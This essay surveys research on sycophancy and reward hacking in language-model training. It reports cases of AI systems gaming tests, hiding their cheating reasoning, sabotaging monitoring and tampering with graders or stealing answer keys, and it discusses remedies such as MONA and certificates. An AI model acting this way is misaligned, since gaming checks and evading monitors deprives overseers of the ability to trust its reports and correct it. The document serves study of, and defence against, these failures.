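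Most of the increase that Blank and colleagues found came from data in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one, rather than from raters who enjoyed agreement. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. Hardly any of the examples showed a user disputing a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in, yet the trained model still learned to do so. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The economic models don't include this kind of pandering, which one adviser picks up from another without any audience rewarding it.

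Much sycophancy also seems to come before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already leaned toward an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, more so when that person was a professor than when it was an unreliable stranger. But base models mostly kept their own answers when a user only said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with further training gave in to this objection more often, and Tülu 3 did so most right after fine-tuning. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 versions from 30 lines of models on moral questions. Most lines already yielded to users before any fine-tuning or preference training, and later training sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered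 it.

This evidence weakens the simple account that approval creates sycophancy, but approval may still contribute. Yang and colleagues note that stronger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. Earlier raters' preference for agreement could have reached OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through that data.

The evidence is also a poor test of verified rewards because they were applied last, after the models had already formed habits. If the training problems included no users with mistaken opinions, agreeing with such a user never lowered the model's reward. Huang and Cai's results include five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For these versions, the base model's responses to pressure predicted between 33 and 94 per cent of the remaining variation in which questions they gave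 in on, compared with at most 15 per cent for models that had gone through fine-tuning and preference training. After reinforcement learning alone, the models seem to have still given in on many of the same questions as the base model.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding one for approval and the other for correct answers. Some of the prompts would include a user's mistaken belief. Wen and colleagues came close in 2024, but their prompts contained no such beliefs.

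## Where verified rewards for AI systems fall short

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and a model in training gets the same reward for writing it as for writing a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Training can make an exploit common even if the model rarely finds it at first. Shapira and colleagues analysed an idealised version of training in which answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 20 per cent of its attempts and passes the tests with an exploit in another 1 per cent. After heavy training, almost every attempt passes, and about one in 21 is an exploit. If the model solves a harder problem in only 0.1 per cent of attempts and uses an exploit in 1 per cent, the same training leaves ten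 exploits for every real solution.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR had detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software, and didn't consider either figure robust. On METR's hardest tasks, 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

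Unlike those tasks, the ones in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) were designed to tempt AI agents into reward hacking. Seven agents were asked to build models that predict an outcome from 50 measurements, and to raise the score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, an agent could look up answers in overlapping data instead of predicting them, which raised the public score but didn't help on a hidden test set. In the third, there was nothing to predict, and an honest agent would have reported that. Judges classed 57 per cent of the runs as reward hacking.

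Half of the runs included a warning in the prompt against such shortcuts, but it lowered the rate of cheating only from 60 to 54 per cent. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often after the warning. The small size of the drop weakens the objection that the agents were just following the prompt's instruction to maximise the public score. Most of the agents also showed they had noticed the problem in a large majority of the runs where they cheated.

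These results come from finished models, so they don't show that verified rewards caused them to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some evidence that they did. Two older DeepSeek models have the same architecture and initial training, but the company then trained one mainly on examples and the other by reinforcement learning. The first exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs and the second in 13.9 per cent. The rest of their later training differed too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites two studies in which they generally did, though each had one company's models as an exception, and a third in which they cheated less.

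The best reply is that developers can repair a bad check. When Thaman removed some opportunities to cheat, exploits fell by 88 per cent with no loss of task success. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, reports a similar success in training. The team logged what a coding model did as well as whether its program passed, and penalised passing by suspicious means. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed by such means fell from 29 to 0.6 per cent, while the share it passed without them rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

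However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the count, so any exploit it missed would have counted as honest work. The Qwen team kept updating the monitor because the model kept finding new exploits, and concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. Penalising a model's reasoning can also backfire. Rogero describes research in which developers penalised models for reasoning openly about cheating, and the models learned to hide that reasoning while still cheating.

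### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that cheating on training tasks can change how a model behaves elsewhere. By Rogero's account, a model that learned to exploit its coding tasks became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that the exploits were allowed, so that using them was not disobedient. Rogero notes that this remedy also has gaps and that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

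Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. The models readily learned to cheat, even when the prompt asked them not to, but other misbehaviour rose inconsistently. Much of the increase came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65 per cent of the time. In one version, the researchers first trained the models on invented documents about reward hacking, which raised misbehaviour in two of the four before any rewards were involved.

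A later experiment by Anthropic researchers produced more severe behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks they knew to be exploitable, taken from real training runs. In simulations, the model attacked outside companies' computers to steal an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. The model never did this before the training. But when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared to behave well.

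This looks like pandering to the grader. Rogero describes a related study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave a model different beliefs about what its user, developer and grader wanted. Over training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences. Checking answers against facts removes the reward for agreeing with a rater's opinions, but a model may still learn to optimize for whatever the check measures.

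Such a habit is hard to find before release. After several Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found no sign of misalignment that severe in its earlier audits.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Even a check that nobody can exploit may teach a model to bluff, because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently despite much work to stop them. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

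Kalai and colleagues criticize the public benchmarks on which companies compete more than any one company's training. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the first says "I don't know" and the second guesses, with a 20 per cent chance of being right each time. The first scores 60. The second scores about 68 and ranks higher, although it has made about 32 false statements. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, with no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who trained a model to admit ignorance would therefore lower its ranking.

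They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. The candid model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 68 − 96, or −28.

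Any confidence target is somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues argue that an arbitrary target works as long as the question states it, because a model with well-calibrated confidence can then do well at every target. Readers learn less from this scheme than from a stated probability, but existing benchmarks could adopt it by adding a sentence of instructions and changing the scoring formula.

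Using such a formula as a training reward carries the opposite risk, that the model will abstain too often. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a confidence target of 75 per cent is the same as giving 0.75 for "I don't know". In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) rewarded a small model for abstaining on school mathematics problems, of which it could solve about 70 per cent. When the reward for abstaining was well above 70 per cent of the reward for a right answer, the model learned to abstain on at least four problems in five, including many it could presumably have solved. Ideally it would have abstained only where it was unsure. Developers who reward abstaining therefore have to set the reward with the model's current ability in mind.

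### Claims that no test can confirm

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments concern an imbalance common in advice, where one answer can be verified and the other can't. A model judges whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a computer can check. But no number of tests can confirm the answer "correct", because the next test might fail. Rewarding "correct" without proof therefore also rewards that answer for every buggy program whose bug the tests miss.

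Two small coding models could find a valid failing input about 70 per cent of the time, so the reward for "buggy" had to be about 1.4 times the reward for "correct" to make that answer worth attempting. When the reward for "buggy" was too low, the models flagged no more than a fifth of buggy programs. When it was about four times the reward for "correct", they called roughly half of the correct programs buggy. With rewards between these levels, they could learn to report bugs without inventing them.

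The models that stopped reporting problems had not necessarily lost the ability to detect them. In a parallel experiment with logic puzzles, the researchers built a simple tool before training that read the true answer from the model's internal activity, and it still worked after the model had stopped giving that answer. They could also prevent much of the damage by setting a high reward for checkable answers at first and lowering it once the model had improved. On the harder puzzles, this kept the model at least 67 per cent honest in three runs, compared with at most 47 per cent when it received the lower reward throughout.

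Developers would like honesty learned on checkable questions to carry over to questions that are hard to check, such as whether to change careers or how a new law will affect people. The evidence on this is indirect and not very encouraging. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, verified rewards did not reduce agreement with users' opinions. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, training on one kind of program did affect answers about another, but the models carried over the verdict they had been rewarded for. Rewarding them for saying "correct" about correct programs made them more likely to say it about buggy ones too. Qi and colleagues' model cheated when it saw a grader and behaved well when it didn't. A model that is honest only because a grader is checking could change in the opposite direction when no check is possible.

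Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts may still improve its advice on questions that are never checked. Much of what makes a forecast accurate, such as looking for contrary evidence, would improve advice on almost anything, and one general habit may be easier for a model to learn than how to tell when its answers will be checked. A developer could test this by rewarding a model only on questions that resolve within weeks, then asking it older questions that took longer to resolve and whose answers the developer knows but the model doesn't. Some of the questions would mention what the user hoped to hear.

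### Rubrics and model graders

For questions with no outcome to check, many developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. A second model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a common way of extending reinforcement learning beyond questions with known answers. The score reflects the second model's judgment of the text, even though it looks like a verified reward.

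Grading an answer against a rubric is more specific than asking a rater which answer they prefer. A rubric can require a medical answer to mention an interaction between two drugs, whatever the patient hopes to hear. But it doesn't penalize errors that its criteria don't cover. If a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets nine of them and also recommends a dangerous dose that no criterion mentions scores 90 per cent, while a safe answer that leaves out three minor points scores 70.

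*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such training on medical and scientific questions and rechecked the results with three stronger models from different companies. When a weak judge was used in training, the model's score rose substantially, but the stronger judges did not confirm the gains. For example, the model had learned to meet one part of a two-part criterion and receive credit for both. Training with a stronger judge reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without it preferred the model from before training.

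Some of what models learn from rubrics is ordinary pandering. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the known exploits. Similarly, the Qwen team's model learned to write longer and longer code when judges graded web pages from the code and screenshots. The team's rubric judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. A judge can therefore compare models well enough and still be a poor source of rewards for single answers.

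*Rubric Dropout* proposes varying the rubric during training so that a model can't settle on one template that satisfies it. This makes a fixed list harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody thought of. Another approach bases the judgment on something closer to an outcome. The Qwen team had software click through each web page and record what happened, and the model then no longer benefited from writing longer code.

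The team also trained a model on the replies of software engineers who used it at work. An engineer who writes "no, revert it" has often seen the code fail, so such replies have some of the advantages of Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings. After the opening request, 20 per cent of the engineers' messages were negative and only 3.5 per cent positive. But another model had to decide which messages were negative and whether each complaint was fair, so a model's judgement affected this reward too.

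### Rewarding results or approving steps in advance

Some AI safety researchers think that rewarding results can be dangerous even when the check usually works, because a system can learn a long plan that nobody understands and that succeeds partly by interfering with the check. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that an overseer judge each step before its consequences are known.

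Ordinary reinforcement learning favours steps that maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

and so a model can learn to take a step that is useful only because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval of the step

The overseer approves each step according to how useful they expect it to be in the long run. The model can still learn far-sighted plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from secretly preparing a later exploit, because the later reward never counts in favour of the earlier step.

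Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, so its measured score was high but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to a lower measured score but better programs.

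The second setting used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

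In the third experiment, a simple program moved blocks on a grid and earned a reward for pushing one into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first block. The ordinary program learned to obstruct the camera's view and collect the reward twice, but the MONA version didn't.

These are small demonstrations. The language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad code at the start so that it had something to learn. But the demonstrations show that removing the incentive can work where a monitor fails, without anyone having to detect the exploit.

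MONA reduces performance because an overseer will not approve a brilliant step that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Because of this loss in performance, and because current models can do only limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend using MONA on them.

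Advance approval also brings back the incentive to pander that checking outcomes was meant to remove. The overseer judges a step without knowing how it will turn out, so a model does well by proposing what the overseer already believes in. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't cure sycophancy in a single answer and that it leaves an incentive to make a plan sound better than it is. Immediate ratings had the same weakness in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, and hindsight ratings largely corrected it.

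An invented example shows what is at stake. A system can choose between three plans for cutting a hospital's waiting times:

| Plan | Overseer's estimate of success | True chance of success | Chance that the figures show success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Reclassify patients so that they leave the list | 0% | 0% | 99% |

Advance approval selects the familiar plan. Rewarding results selects the unfamiliar plan, which is the best of the three, only if somebody protects the figures. Otherwise it selects the third plan. Rewarding results therefore works only if overseers who can't follow a plan can still recognise its result, and the system can't alter what they see. Advance approval works only if overseers can judge a single step well enough to reject a harmful one, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Farquhar and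 colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. That helps only if the harm is visible in one step, and a dangerous plan might consist of steps that all look harmless.

Combining the two approaches is difficult. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. In the loan experiment, the model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the exploit returned. Developers might instead choose overseers by their record of forecasting other people's projects, which would reward good judgement without letting the system influence the results. Another compromise is to let the system look a few steps ahead. In the camera experiment, with a suitable limit on how far ahead it looked, the system performed well without tampering, even when the overseer's approval was quite inaccurate.

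### Systems more capable than their raters

The Qwen team argues that checking a coding agent's solution has already become harder than producing one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, likewise finds that verification, not ability, is often the limiting obstacle. But a rater can check some of a system's claims without matching its ability. For example, someone who couldn't have found a bug can still confirm it by running the input that triggers it.

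| What the system claims | What a less capable rater could check afterwards | What would stay unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| This theorem is true | Whether a proof checker accepts the proof | Whether the formal statement means what the rater had in mind |
| This program has a bug | Whether it fails on the input supplied | Whether it has other bugs |
| Unemployment will be below 5 per cent next June | The published figure | Whether the reasoning was sound |
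| This plan is the best available | How the chosen plan turned out | How the others would have turned out |
| This plan has no harmful side effects | Any harm that somebody finds | Harm that is hidden, or that comes later |
| I did only what you asked | Records that the system could not change | Anything the records don't cover |

Raters can most easily check claims that something exists, because the system can produce the thing. Claims that something is absent, such as a bug or a side effect, are much harder to check, and they include most assurances that a plan is safe.

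A very capable system can sometimes give raters a way to check its claim that something is absent, such as an error in a program. If a programmer formally specifies what a program must do, the system can supply a computer-checked proof that the program always does it. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, either answer could come with a certificate that a checker could verify. When the researchers rewarded only answers with valid certificates, the model stayed at least 90 per cent honest throughout training. Few questions outside mathematics and software can be checked this way, and somebody still has to decide whether the formal requirement matches what people want.

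Every check in the table also depends on evidence that the system can't alter. Qi and colleagues' model would tamper with its own reward, and a published figure can't serve as a check on a system that can change it. An overseer weaker than the system may therefore do more good by protecting the records than by trying to follow the system's reasoning.

The hardest claim to check may be that a system no longer cheats. METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested they would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.
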